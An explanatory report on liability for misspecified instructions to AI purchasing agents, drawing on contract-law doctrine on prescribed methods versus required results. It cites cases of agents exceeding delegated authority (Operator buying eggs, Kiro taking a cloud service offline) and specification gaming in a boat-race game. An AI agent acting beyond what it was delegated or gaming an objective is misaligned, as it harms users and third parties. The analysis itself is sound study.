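# Who bears the cost of misspecified instructions given to AI agents

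## Instructions to AI agents and how they go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, such as running code or placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. A principal can either specify a method or name a result and leave the method open. Either kind of instruction can be defective, and an agent that acts on a defective one can cost somebody money before anyone notices. Contract law, especially for construction contracts, has long used the distinction between method and result to decide who pays when an instruction to a human contractor turns out to be wrong. Nobody has settled whether the same rule suits AI agents.

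### A stock order

Suppose a shop sells 200 units a week of a perishable product. Each unit costs $10, delivery takes 14 days, the supplier doesn't accept returns, and the goods keep for about two weeks after they arrive. The owner tells an AI purchasing agent to order weekly sales multiplied by delivery time in days. The agent multiplies 200 by 14 and orders 2,800 units.

The shop needed 400 units, which is two weeks of sales. The formula gives seven times that amount because it multiplies a weekly rate by a number of days. Either "daily sales times days" or "weekly sales times weeks" would have worked. The extra 2,400 units spoil, at a loss of $24,000. The agent did the arithmetic correctly and placed the order the formula specified.

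Suppose the owner had said only "do not run out, do not over-order". Without the formula there is no unit error, but the agent has to estimate how much the shop will sell over the coming weeks (200 is only an average), decide whether to believe the supplier's 14 days, and choose how much spare stock to carry, all of which the formula had fixed. It also has to balance the risk of running out against the risk of over-ordering, because when sales vary from week to week, no order size is guaranteed to avoid both.

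The right order size depends on the profit from each sale and the loss from each spoiled unit, and the owner's instruction gives neither. Suppose the shop earns $5 on each unit it sells and loses $10 on each unit that spoils. One more unit is worth ordering only if its chance *p* of selling satisfies 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3. So the agent should stop when the last unit has a two-thirds chance of selling, and the shop will then run out in roughly two delivery periods out of three. If the shop earns $30 a unit instead, the threshold drops to one quarter and the shop runs out about one time in four. In the $5 case, an owner who keeps finding the shelf empty will probably think, wrongly, that the agent disobeyed.

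Real purchasing agents already work under instructions this loose. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of nearly everything except making the coffee. Staff told it to try to run the café profitably, be friendly, and work out the operational details itself, AP (2026) reported. It ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to the lab's account, quoted by Willison (2026), it also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones were spoiling too fast. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November the café was still not making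 a profit and logged fewer than ten purchases on most days.

These mistakes may have causes other than the vague instruction. The lab blames the agent's limited context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. When old orders drop out of it, the agent has no trace of having placed them. That would explain the bread and perhaps the napkins. It explains the tomatoes less well, because there the agent had identified a real problem but chose a remedy that, by AP's account, no dish on the menu could use.

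### Three levels of specification

The café shows why it helps to be strict about what counts as a bad instruction. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use "specification" for the job of getting across to a machine learning system what the people who design it want from it. They divide it into three levels, which are standard in alignment research (the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want):

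- The **ideal specification** is the full description of what the person wants. In their example, a robot should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else.
- The **design specification** is what the person actually puts into the system. For the mug, this might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness.
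- The **revealed specification** is what the system turns out to do.

In the stock order, the ideal specification is an order that covers two weeks of sales, the design specification is the owner's formula, and the revealed specification is an order for 2,800 units. The problem is the gap between the first two, which *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls misspecification. Here, too, the word means a gap between what the principal wants and what the principal tells the agent to do.

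Some writers use "misspecification" more widely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the term whenever the revealed specification departs from the ideal one, whatever the cause. The difference matters when money is at stake. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that in November 2026 an investor's shopping agent bought him 72 eggs, although eggs were not on his list, and could not explain why. This is misspecification under the wide definition, but under the narrow one it is the agent's error, because nothing was wrong with the list. It would then be odd to make the investor pay on the ground that his instructions were bad.

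The term "design specification" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In AI alignment, it means the instruction as the owner wrote it. In US contract law, it means an instruction that fixes how the work is to be done, as opposed to a performance specification, which fixes the result. "Do not run out, do not over-order" is therefore a design specification in the alignment sense but a performance specification in the legal sense. This report uses "prescriptive specification" for the legal idea of a fixed method.

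The alignment terms also need some adjusting before they fit a shop owner typing a sentence. Rudner and Toner, and Kenton and colleagues, were mostly concerned with developers who train a system on a mathematical objective. In a well-known case, OpenAI researchers rewarded points in a boat-racing game, assuming that points would go with finishing quickly, and the boat drove in circles collecting power-ups. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The boat had no information about the purpose of races, but a purchasing agent built on a language model has been trained on plenty of text about weeks, days and rotting fruit. It could detect that 2,800 units is a fourteen-week supply of something that keeps for two weeks. If the agent then queries the formula or quietly orders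 400, the revealed specification can be better than the design specification. It makes sense to ask what the agent ought to have done only because this is possible.

### Why instructions are incomplete

Owners should respond to cases like the stock order by writing better instructions, but there are good reasons to think this helps only up to a point, and that the point comes early. The clearest statement of these reasons comes from the economics of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the idea of a complete contract, which specifies what each side must do in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes complete contracts. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

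Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts have gaps and match each to a reason why developers misspecify the rewards they train AI systems on. Most of these reasons also apply to a user's instructions, though that extends their argument. People cannot think of every contingency. Thinking and drafting take effort. Some requirements, such as "fresh enough", are hard to describe in terms that anyone could check. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later, or because they expect a court to fill it in. Strategic silence, where one side keeps quiet to protect private information, applies least well, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say of machines and their designers. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

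The owner's formula doesn't fit this well, however, because it leaves nothing out. It is clear but wrong, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set aside drafting mistakes as the less interesting case. The argument from cost still applies. Suppose that checking an instruction properly costs $50 of the owner's time, and that one instruction in a thousand hides a $24,000 mistake. The expected loss from not checking is $24 per instruction, so a sensible owner doesn't check, and occasionally loses $24,000. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. If an agent can spot the mistake for a few cents, checking becomes worthwhile.

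People manage with incomplete contracts because they read implied terms into them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in the reward mentions vases. A human worker paid per box would walk round the vase even if her contract didn't mention vases either. She reads the contract as including terms supplied by courts, customs and her own prospects of future work, and one of those terms is that she should not smash things on the way. A human purchasing clerk would bring the same background to the owner's formula, and would know not to buy fourteen weeks of lettuce without a written rule against it.

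*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle unclear instructions, using seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted the tasks in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear context mostly made the agents use more computation. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

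The last pair of numbers shows the same problem as the vase example. The boxes reach the other side of the room but the vase is broken, and a principal who checks only whether the job got done will see nothing wrong. The 73 points are closer to a measure of what the principal loses when a rule is left out than of the agent's carelessness, because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of rules, including rules the agent could not see. The benchmark tests gaps in instructions, so it has no direct bearing on an instruction like the owner's, which supplies everything the agent needs but gets one thing wrong.

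Gaps of this kind are common outside the laboratory. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on when coding agents should ask users questions, describes real requests as frequently underspecified. Such gaps also make it hard to tell a bad instruction from a bad agent. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented incidents, class this as the agent overstepping what the user had delegated. That seems right, because the journalist failed to say "don't buy them" only in the sense that the box-carrier's employer failed to mention the vase.

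### Who can be left with the loss

The shop owner in the example bought the agent, gave the instruction and owned the goods, so the loss seems to have an obvious home. Usually more people are involved. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority drew up with a group of lawyers, sets out the roles. Five of them matter most for a bad instruction:

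- the **user**, who gives the agent its task;
- the **deployer**, the organisation that puts the agent to work for its own purposes or its customers;
- the **firm that builds the agent** out of a model and a set of tools, which IMDA calls the system provider;
- the **model developer**, which trains the underlying model;
- the **third party**, who neither gave the instruction nor supplied the agent, and suffers from the result.

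IMDA also lists the suppliers of tools and of platforms for building agents, and warns that one organisation can fill several roles. The owner of a single shop both deploys the agent and uses it. In a chain of shops, head office deploys the agent and a branch manager uses it. The manager might have typed the faulty formula, head office might have written it into the agent's standing instructions, or the software firm might have shipped it as a default setting that nobody in the shop read. The agent orders 2,800 units in each case, but the argument for leaving the loss with the shop looks much weaker in the last one.

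Agents' mistakes can affect third parties more easily than the stock order suggests. When the Stockholm café's agent got an order wrong, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. Willison objects that those suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. The harm can be much larger, as when Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues point out that the people it cut off had never dealt with the agent. An economist whom AP interviewed about the café asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

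An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone anything. IMDA suggests that where an agent's conduct matches its instructions, existing doctrines can "look through" it to whoever gave the instructions. IMDA considers agents that deviate from their instructions a harder problem, and builds its main hypothetical around one. The stock order is hard because the agent did follow its instructions, when a competent clerk would have raised a concern first.

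Any rule about who pays will also shape how firms build agents. If the builder pays whenever its agent follows a bad formula, it has reason to sell agents that constantly interrupt their owners. If it pays only when the agent departs from instructions, it has reason to sell agents that order the 2,800 units without asking. So two questions can't be answered separately for long: what an agent should do with an instruction that looks wrong (follow it, ask, depart from it or decline), and who should pay for the 2,400 units that nobody can sell.

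## Prescribed methods and required results in contract law

Under US contract law, a customer who prescribes a method usually pays for the loss if the method turns out to be defective, but if the customer specifies only a result, the cost can fall on whoever agreed to produce it. The rule developed in construction disputes, many with the government as the customer, and judges trace it to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). English courts approach the problem differently.

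### The dry dock and the sewer

Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A 6-foot brick sewer crossed the site, and he had to reroute a section of it before the main work could begin. The government's plans prescribed the dimensions, material and location of the new section. Spearin built it as prescribed, and the government accepted it.

About a year later, heavy rain fell during a high tide. Water backed up the sewer, the pressure broke the new section in several places, and the excavation flooded. A dam in a connecting 7-foot sewer, outside the dry dock site, had caused the break by diverting most of the water into the section Spearin had built. The dam appeared on neither the city's plan nor the government's, and the officials handling the contract didn't know it existed. They knew that the sewers in that low ground had overflowed before,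 but nobody had told Spearin. He had inspected the site only superficially and had made no special examination of the sewers.

Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted liability for the next flood. The government insisted that all of this was the contractor's responsibility. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Secretary of the Navy annulled the contract, and other contractors finished the dock to different plans. By then Spearin had spent $210,939.18 and received $129,758.32, which left him $81,180.86 short. The lower court awarded him that shortfall plus the $60,000 profit he would have made, a total of $141,180.86. The government said it owed him $7,907.98, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the full judgment.

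Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote the opinion, began with the rule that someone who agrees to do a possible thing for a fixed price gets no extra money when it proves harder than expected. A builder therefore normally takes the risk that the soil will sink. The position changes when the contractor has to build to the customer's plans. By prescribing the sewer's character, dimensions and location, the government had promised that "if the specifications were complied with, the sewer would be adequate". The court read this promise into the contract although neither side had written it down, and lawyers call it the implied warranty of specifications.

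Brandeis added that if the contract had not provided for relocating the sewer, Spearin might have borne the risk that the existing drains would prove inadequate. He could then have had to pay for the same storm damage to the excavation. The government lost because it had chosen the sewer, even though neither side knew about the dam.

### Clauses that tell the contractor to check

The government had tried to protect itself with three clauses. The first required bidders to examine the site and inform themselves of the actual conditions. The second required the contractor to check the plans on receipt and report any discrepancies, and the third made him responsible for the entire work until the government accepted it. Read literally, these clauses seem to make the contractor responsible for a burst sewer.

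Brandeis read these clauses narrowly. The duty to examine the site did not require Spearin to research the neighbourhood's history to find out whether the prescribed sewer would be adequate, and the duty to check the plans did not require him to judge whether they would achieve their purpose. The general clause about responsibility could not limit rights that arose from specific terms. This reading also has a practical justification, though Brandeis didn't give it. If checking the plans meant vouching for the design, every bidder would have to redo the engineering before naming a price, even though most would not get the job.

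In the Federal Circuit's *White v. Edsall Construction Company, Inc.* (2002), the Army had ordered helicopter hangars for the Montana National Guard whose tilting doors weighed about 21,000 pounds each. The drawings showed each door hanging from three points that shared the weight equally. A note in capital letters required the contractor to verify the "details, arrangements, loads, attachments" and other items before bidding, and to include the cost of any changes in the bid. After the award, the door subcontractor found that three points would not work but four would, and claimed an extra $70,000.

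The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal contract disputes, ruled against the Army. It held that only "express and specific" disclaimers overcome the warranty. The note required the contractor to check door details such as weight and dimensions, but it contained no clear warning that the design itself might not work. The court agreed that the Army could have drafted a contract that shifted the design risk, so the warranty is a default that customers can avoid with clear enough language. The warranty also does not excuse a contractor who ignores an obvious mistake, but the mistake in this case was not obvious.

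*Legal Perspective of Performance Specifications*, a chapter in a National Academies Press guide for project managers, lists other wording that has failed to shift the risk. Owners have called a fixed method "discretionary" or "for guidance purposes only". These labels failed because the rest of the document still specified what the contractor had to build.

### How much discretion the contractor had

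The implied warranty therefore applies only when the customer prescribed a method. Judges most often quote the definitions in the Federal Circuit's *Stuyvesant Dredging Company v. the United States* (1987). Design specifications, which carry the warranty, "explicitly state how the contract is to be performed" and allow no departures. A performance specification names "the results to be obtained" and lets the contractor choose the method.

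Stuyvesant had contracted to dredge the entrance channel at Corpus Christi, Texas, back to its original shape and size. It planned to finish in 33 days but needed 24 more because it hit dense material that was hard to remove. It argued that the contract was prescriptive and had misdescribed the material, because a table gave average densities between 1.380 and 1.675 kilograms per litre and some of the dredged material was nearer 1.9. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the contract specified the channel's final shape and left the dredging method entirely to the company. The table was only informational, and it came with a warning that averages were not maximums and an instruction to look at the records of earlier dredging. Stuyvesant had not looked at those records, which showed densities above 2 kilograms per litre.

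The Federal Circuit's *Blake Construction Company, Inc. v. the United States* (1993) was harder to classify than the dredging case, and it supplies the test that courts now use. The Navy was replacing hospital buildings in San Diego, and its drawings showed electrical conduits running overhead along a corridor about 1,000 feet long. Notes called the drawings "diagrammatic" and told the contractor to move conduits as necessary to keep clear of other trades. The electrical subcontractor took this as permission to put the conduits underground. The Navy made it take them out and hang them overhead. The trial court found that underground installation was better and was normal industry practice, and awarded $1,679,260 for the extra cost.

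The Federal Circuit reversed the award. It said the labels "design" and "performance" only help a court discuss a contract, and that the issue was how much discretion this contract gave the contractor. A court decides that by reading the whole document as a reasonably intelligent contractor would. Every drawing showed the conduits overhead, and the drawings would have been pointless if the contractor could run them underground. The contractor could therefore route the conduits around pipes and ducts but had to keep them overhead. It made no difference that underground was better, because a customer may choose an unusual or inferior method.

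Blake also argued that instructions nobody can follow exactly must be performance specifications. The court called this nonsensical. If it were right, any prescribed method would stop being prescribed as soon as somebody found a fault in it, and the warranty would not cover the very cases it exists for.

*Blake* was about the contractor's freedom to choose its method, and the warranty played no direct part in the result. But courts use the same test to decide whether the warranty applies, so a contractor who argues for a loose reading in order to choose its own method is also arguing against its own protection if that method fails.

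### Two conceptual designs

Two Federal Circuit rulings from 2025 show how fine the distinction can be. Both concerned design-build contracts, in which the government supplies a partial design and the contractor completes and builds it. In both cases, the government described its drawings as conceptual. The rulings are nonprecedential, so they don't bind later panels of the court.

*Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA*, a 2025 Federal Circuit case, concerned a utilities plant that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, wanted for the Department of Homeland Security's headquarters. GSA's design was about 30% complete, and the agency warned bidders that the documents were preliminary and "conceptual in nature". One drawing included the instruction to "match existing building foundations", which were 18 inches thick, but Balfour Beatty had to build a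 slab 43 to 53 inches thick to carry the equipment and columns.

A contract appeals board had refused to compensate the company. GSA had also supplied calculations calling for 24 inches, and the board thought the company should have asked about the conflict before the award. The Federal Circuit held that "match existing building foundations" was definite enough to be prescriptive, and so carried the warranty, even though the package was elsewhere described as conceptual. Even the 24 inches in the conflicting calculations was only about half of what the building needed. The court sent the claim back to the board without setting an amount.

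Balfour Beatty lost on the ventilation issue. Generators that met the requirements were too big for the space, and making the space taller cost money. GSA had told bidders to assume compliance when setting their prices, and the court classed the requirements as a performance specification, which carried no warranty. The court's reasoning on this point is only a few sentences long and doesn't discuss who had set the height of the space. If GSA had set it, the case looks less simple, because the contractor had to achieve a required result within a limit that GSA had imposed.

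The Federal Circuit decided *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025) ten weeks later. Sheffield Korte had won a $21,427,802 contract for an Army Reserve centre in Maryland. The concept drawing showed a "stormwater management facility" in one part of the site, and the company priced a centralised system, in which water collects in a single feature such as a pond. Maryland required a decentralised system, with many small features. Sheffield Korte asked for $1.8 million more. The Army Corps of Engineers refused the request but raised the contract price by $418,406 to cover some of the expense. It later said it had paid that money in error and asked for it back.

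The Federal Circuit sided with the Corps on both sums. The drawing did not specify a type of system, and even if it seemed to show a centralised one, nothing required the contractor to build it. The drawing described the facility as approximate and left the contractor to determine the "actual size and location". Under the written specification, the contractor had to follow local requirements, obtain the permits and refine the concept accordingly.

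The two outcomes can be distinguished by whether the contractor could have followed the instruction and still built what it eventually built. Balfour Beatty could not match an 18-inch foundation with a slab of more than 43 inches, but Sheffield Korte could install 19 small drainage devices, as it did, without contradicting any Army requirement.

The company still had a respectable argument, which it made in its request for Supreme Court review, Sheffield Korte Joint Venture's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025, No. 25-560). The specifications stated that the government had accepted the concept design. An Army manual told the government's designers to check state requirements with local officials and to produce a concept that would be workable even if the contractor made "little effort to improve" it. The company had relied on the drawing when it set its price. It argued that the government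 should pay when it misleads a bidder with wrong information, even if that information was not binding.

Older case law gives this some support. The petition cites a 1914 decision, *Hollerbach v. United States*, in which the government's specifications described the material behind a dam as stone, sawdust and sediment. The material was something else, and the government had to pay even though the description did not prescribe a method of work. Brandeis relied on the same decision in Spearin's case. A customer might therefore have to pay either because it bound the contractor to a bad method or because it misled the contractor about a fact. These two grounds usually lead to the same result, but they differ when a drawing suggests something without requiring it. In that situation, the Federal Circuit's test covers only what the contractor had to do. The manual doesn't help Sheffield Korte much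 under that test, since it was addressed to the government's designers and the contract itself required the company to follow local rules.

The Supreme Court denied the petition on January 12, 2026, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army*. The denial leaves the ruling in place without deciding whether it was correct. Goo (2026), a construction lawyer, thinks the ruling weakened contractors' protection under Spearin's case. That is probably true for companies that price a job from a concept drawing. But the ruling applied the same test as the hospital corridor case, and Balfour Beatty had just won under that test with documents that were no less conceptual.

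### One document, both kinds

Courts classify the particular term that caused the loss, not the contract as a whole, which is why Balfour Beatty won on the slab and lost on the ventilation under the same contract. The National Academies Press guide gives the example of a performance specification in a bridge contract, which tells the builder to drive piles at least 55 feet down, until each can bear 650 tons. If the owner also specifies the size of the hammer and limits jetting (loosening the ground with water), the specification mixes required results with prescribed methods, and liability for cracked piles would depend on which part caused the cracking.

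Whether a specification prescribes a method or requires a result doesn't depend on how precise it is. LexBlog's *differentiating between design and performance specifications* (2025) reports a dispute over a requirement that the ground slope away from a building at a 2% grade. The appeals board called it a performance specification. The 2% grade is a result, and the contractor was free to design its own way of achieving it. "Match existing building foundations" is prescriptive, even though it contains no number.

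A more reliable sign of a prescribed method is whether the contractor needs permission to use a different one. The Army's note on the hangar drawings required its architect's approval for any change. The Federal Circuit counted that against the Army, because a contractor free to choose the method could have used four lifting points without asking anyone.

### What the contractor must prove

A contractor can use the warranty to claim extra costs, as Balfour Beatty did, or as a defence when the customer sues over bad work. The Washington Supreme Court considered the defence in *Lake Hills Investments, LLC v. Rushforth Construction Co., Inc* (2021). A developer had sued its builder over eight areas of defective work, including a badly cracked garage floor. The builder blamed the plans, and one of its experts testified that the steel reinforcement they required in the slab had caused the cracking.

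The trial judge told the jury that the builder had to prove three things about each area: that the developer supplied the plans and specifications, that the builder followed them, and that the defect resulted from a fault in them. The developer wanted the word "solely" added, so that any bad workmanship would defeat the defence. The Washington Supreme Court held that the defence is complete if the design caused all the damage, but that if bad workmanship also contributed, the builder is not liable only for the part the design caused. The trial judge had given the example of a defect due half to the plans and half to poor workmanship, where the builder could disclaim only the half due to the plans. The Supreme Court found the jury instruction potentially misleading on this point but let the verdict stand, because the instructions as a whole had allowed the jury to divide the blame.

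*Washington Supreme Court Clarifies Affirmative Defense of Design Defects*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the contractor's burden as proving that it relied on the plans, that they were defective, and what effect the defect had. The requirement to have followed the plans can bar recovery even when the plans were defective. In an earlier case that the Washington Supreme Court reviewed, a contractor could not recover its extra costs because it had departed from the owner's plans.

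The court justified the defence as "fairness based on control". A contractor who followed a defective design should not pay for the damage because "he was not the source of the defects". In the dry dock contract, the government controlled the choice of sewer. It did not control the dam in the 7-foot sewer, which nobody involved had intended and the officials did not know about. Spearin could not have made his section larger or put it elsewhere and still performed the contract. Discretion is therefore a sensible test, because it measures how much of the choice each side kept.

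### Four prompts

Courts developed the discretion test for contracts between businesses. It can also be used to sort instructions to an AI agent, although that doesn't settle who should pay. For the shop that needs 400 units, the test for each prompt is whether the agent could have ordered 400 without permission and still followed its instructions.

The instruction "Order weekly sales multiplied by delivery time in days" fixes the quantity at 2,800, and the agent has no more control over that quantity than Spearin had over the width of the sewer. The agent may still choose what time of day to place the order, but similar discretion did not make the conduit drawings a performance specification. The prompt is prescriptive as to quantity, which caused the loss.

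*"Let no more than 2% of the stock spoil, and keep the shelf full. Delivery takes 14 days."* This prompt lets the agent order 400 units or any other number it thinks will work. The 2% limit, like the 2% slope, is a precise measure of a result. If the agent buys 2,800 units, it chose the bad method itself. But if the supplier takes 21 days and the shop runs out, the shortage comes from a delivery time that the owner stated without qualification, as the government did with the rubble behind the dam. An owner who had written "delivery averages 14 days, check with the supplier" would be closer to the Corps's position in the dredging case.

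*"I usually multiply weekly sales by delivery time in days. Treat that as a rough guide and work out the right quantity yourself."* This instruction is not prescriptive, although it looks that way, because the owner left the size of the order to the agent, which could have ordered 400 units and complied in full. The formula therefore has the same status as Sheffield Korte's concept drawing, even though it contains the same unit error as before and a careless agent would still buy 2,800 units. Anyone who thinks misleading information should be enough to make the customer pay will dislike this result. They may also doubt that a shop owner typing in a hurry chose the words "rough guide" as carefully as the Corps prepared its drawings.

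Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent, "You run the stockroom, so use your judgement. For the December order, match last year's." The owner has left most decisions to the agent but has fixed the quantity of the December order as firmly as GSA fixed the foundations. If last year's order was for 900 units because the shop then had a second branch, and the shop now needs only 400, the agent can't order 400 and still match last year's order. The extra 500 units result from the owner's choice, despite the opening words about judgement.

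The owner might add "double-check everything before you order" to any of these. On Brandeis's reading of the checking clauses, that requires the agent to check that it has the right sales figure and has multiplied correctly, but not to judge whether weekly sales times days is a sensible way to stock a shop. An owner who wants the agent to judge that too has to say so in the prompt, for instance by writing "this formula may be wrong, so work out whether we could sell that much before it spoils".

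## When the prescribed method cannot give the required result

Suppose the shop owner keeps the formula, weekly sales multiplied by delivery time in days, and adds, "Never hold more than four weeks' stock." Four weeks' sales come to 800 units, but the formula gives 2,800. The owner has prescribed both a method and a result, and no order can satisfy both.

The agent can order 2,800 units and break the limit, or order 800 or fewer and break the formula. The limit doesn't determine the right quantity either, since the shop needs only 400 units. An order of 800, the most the limit allows, is four weeks' supply of goods that keep for two, so 400 units would spoil at a loss of $4,000. That is far less than the $24,000 the shop would lose on an order of 2,800.

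Since at least the 1880s, human contractors have accepted contracts that prescribe a method and also require a result. English, Scottish and Canadian judges have usually held them responsible for the result, even when the customer's method could not produce it.

### The wind farm foundations

Lord Neuberger gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment in the leading modern case, *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). The energy company E.ON had hired the contractor MT Højgaard (MTH) to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg in the Solway Firth. Each foundation had a monopile (a steel tube just over four metres across) and a 120-tonne transition piece that joined it to the turbine. Grout held the two parts together.

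In its technical requirements, E.ON told MTH to follow J101, a standard for offshore turbines from the Norwegian certification agency Det Norske Veritas (DNV). E.ON also required that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect" without planned replacement.

J101 contained an equation for the friction between grout and steel. One input, δ, was the height of the irregularities on the steel surface. Designers were to set it at 0.00037 times the pile's radius, which gives about 0.74 mm for a radius of two metres. This was about ten times too large, as the right figure was nearer 0.07 mm. Grout grips a rough surface better than a smooth one, so the equation greatly overstated the strength of the joint. MTH relied on it and left out shear keys, which are ridges on the steel that help the grout to hold. DNV checked and approved the design.

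MTH finished the work in February 2009. Later that year transition pieces began slipping at Egmond aan Zee, a Dutch wind farm, and DNV found its mistake and warned the industry. The Robin Rigg foundations started to slip in April 2010. MTH and E.ON agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million and asked the courts which of them should pay.

The trial judge rejected E.ON's claim that MTH had been negligent, but held it liable because the foundations did not meet the 20-year requirement. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It thought the rest of the contract indicated that MTH only had to follow J101 and take ordinary professional care, and it called the 20-year paragraph "too slender a thread" to support such a demanding promise. In August 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's order. MTH therefore had to pay for DNV's mistake in a standard that E.ON had chosen.

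Nobody can guarantee that a structure at sea will last 20 years, and Neuberger was inclined to read the paragraph as a promise about the design. On that reading, MTH had promised foundations whose risk of failure was no higher than the risk allowed under J101. That risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, or at most about 0.2% over 20 years. He didn't have to choose between the readings because MTH had broken its promise on either one.

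### Reconciling the two terms

Neuberger considered contracts that require an item both to follow a prescribed design and to meet prescribed criteria, when an item built exactly to the design is certain to miss the criteria. A court can read such a contract in three ways. It can hold that the terms are inconsistent, so the contractor has promised the impossible and must pay damages. It can hold that the contractor must improve any part of the design that would cause the failure. Or it can hold that the criteria apply only to the parts of the design that the customer left open.

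The choice matters for the stock order. If the agent has to improve a faulty method, it should drop the formula and order no more than 800 units. If the stock limit covers only purchases for which the owner gave no formula, the agent should order 2,800. If the terms are simply inconsistent, the agent fails whatever it does.

Neuberger said that the right reading depends on the contract, but that courts are "generally inclined" to enforce the criteria in full, even if the customer specified or approved the design. He reasoned that a contractor who agrees to both the design and the criteria can be expected to take the risk that they conflict.

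The wording of E.ON's contract made the case easier. The design section began by stressing that its requirements were minimums, and it made MTH responsible for identifying where the works needed something more rigorous. So where two requirements differed, the more demanding one prevailed. MTH had to be at least as cautious as J101's value for δ required, but it was free to assume smoother steel and design a stronger joint.

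Neuberger added that he would have reached the same result without those clauses, because nobody could have supposed that MTH would break the contract by using a lower value. The contract also let MTH propose departures from standards and left it to decide whether to use shear keys.

So the method and the result at Robin Rigg did not really conflict, since a stronger joint would have satisfied both. In the stock order, they do conflict. The owner's formula gives an exact number, not a minimum or a maximum, so buying fewer units would break it. If the owner had written "order *no more than* weekly sales multiplied by delivery time in days", the agent could have bought 400 units and complied with everything.

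### The older cases

Some of the older decisions that Neuberger reviewed are closer to the stock order, because the contractor could not comply. In *Hydraulic Engineering v Spencer* (1886), the customer supplied the plans for 15 cast-iron cylinders and required them to withstand a pressure of 25 hundredweight per square inch. The English Court of Appeal accepted that casting them to those plans inevitably produced a flaw, but still held the manufacturer liable. A Scottish court had taken the same view a year earlier of shipbuilders who promised a ship that would carry 1,800 tons, built to a model the customer had approved. The shipbuilders argued that no ship built to that model could carry so much, and the court replied that they had undertaken a contract they could not fulfil.

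*Steel Company of Canada v Willand Management* (1966) concerned three leaking roofs. The builder had followed the customer's defective requirements but had guaranteed that the work would stay weathertight. Citing a New York decision, the builder argued that such a guarantee promised only as much weathertightness as the plans would allow. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument. It approved a textbook statement that the duty to build something that works generally overrides the duty to follow the plans, and that the builder can't charge extra for changing the plans.

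*Thorn v Mayor of London* (1876) is usually cited as the first case in this line, but it dealt with whether a customer implicitly promises that the method it specifies will work. A contractor was replacing Blackfriars Bridge in London, and the specification required iron caissons, which are chambers for building foundations under water. The caissons proved useless, and changing the plan delayed him and cost him money. The House of Lords unanimously rejected his argument that the customer had made such a promise, and two judges indicated that a contractor who bids without checking whether a specification is practicable is himself to blame.

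Neuberger thought *Thorn* only indirectly relevant to conflicts between a method and a result. But it is very relevant to a comparison with the United States, because the contractor argued for the same implied promise that the US Supreme Court read into Spearin's contract 42 years later.

### How far English and US law differ

If a contract prescribes a method without specifying a result, who bears the extra cost when the method fails depends entirely on the starting presumption. A contractor in Thorn's position bears it, while one in Spearin's position can recover it, although neither contract mentions the risk.

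The presumption also matters when a contract prescribes a method and a result without ranking them. The Canadian roofing case is the clearest example, since the builder's guarantee would have been worth less under the New York decision. Spearin's case partly supports the New York approach, because Justice Brandeis refused to let a general clause about responsibility for the work override the specific requirements for the sewer. But a promise that foundations will last 20 years is much more specific than a clause making the contractor responsible for the site, and a US court might well enforce it.

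A contract's wording matters most when it tells the contractor to correct the method. The Army's note about its hangar doors was too vague to shift the design risk under American law. E.ON told MTH to look for places where the stated requirements were not rigorous enough, which is much closer to the express warning that American courts want. MTH could also have added shear keys or used a lower δ without breaking the contract, so an American court might have decided that J101 gave it too much discretion for the warranty to apply.

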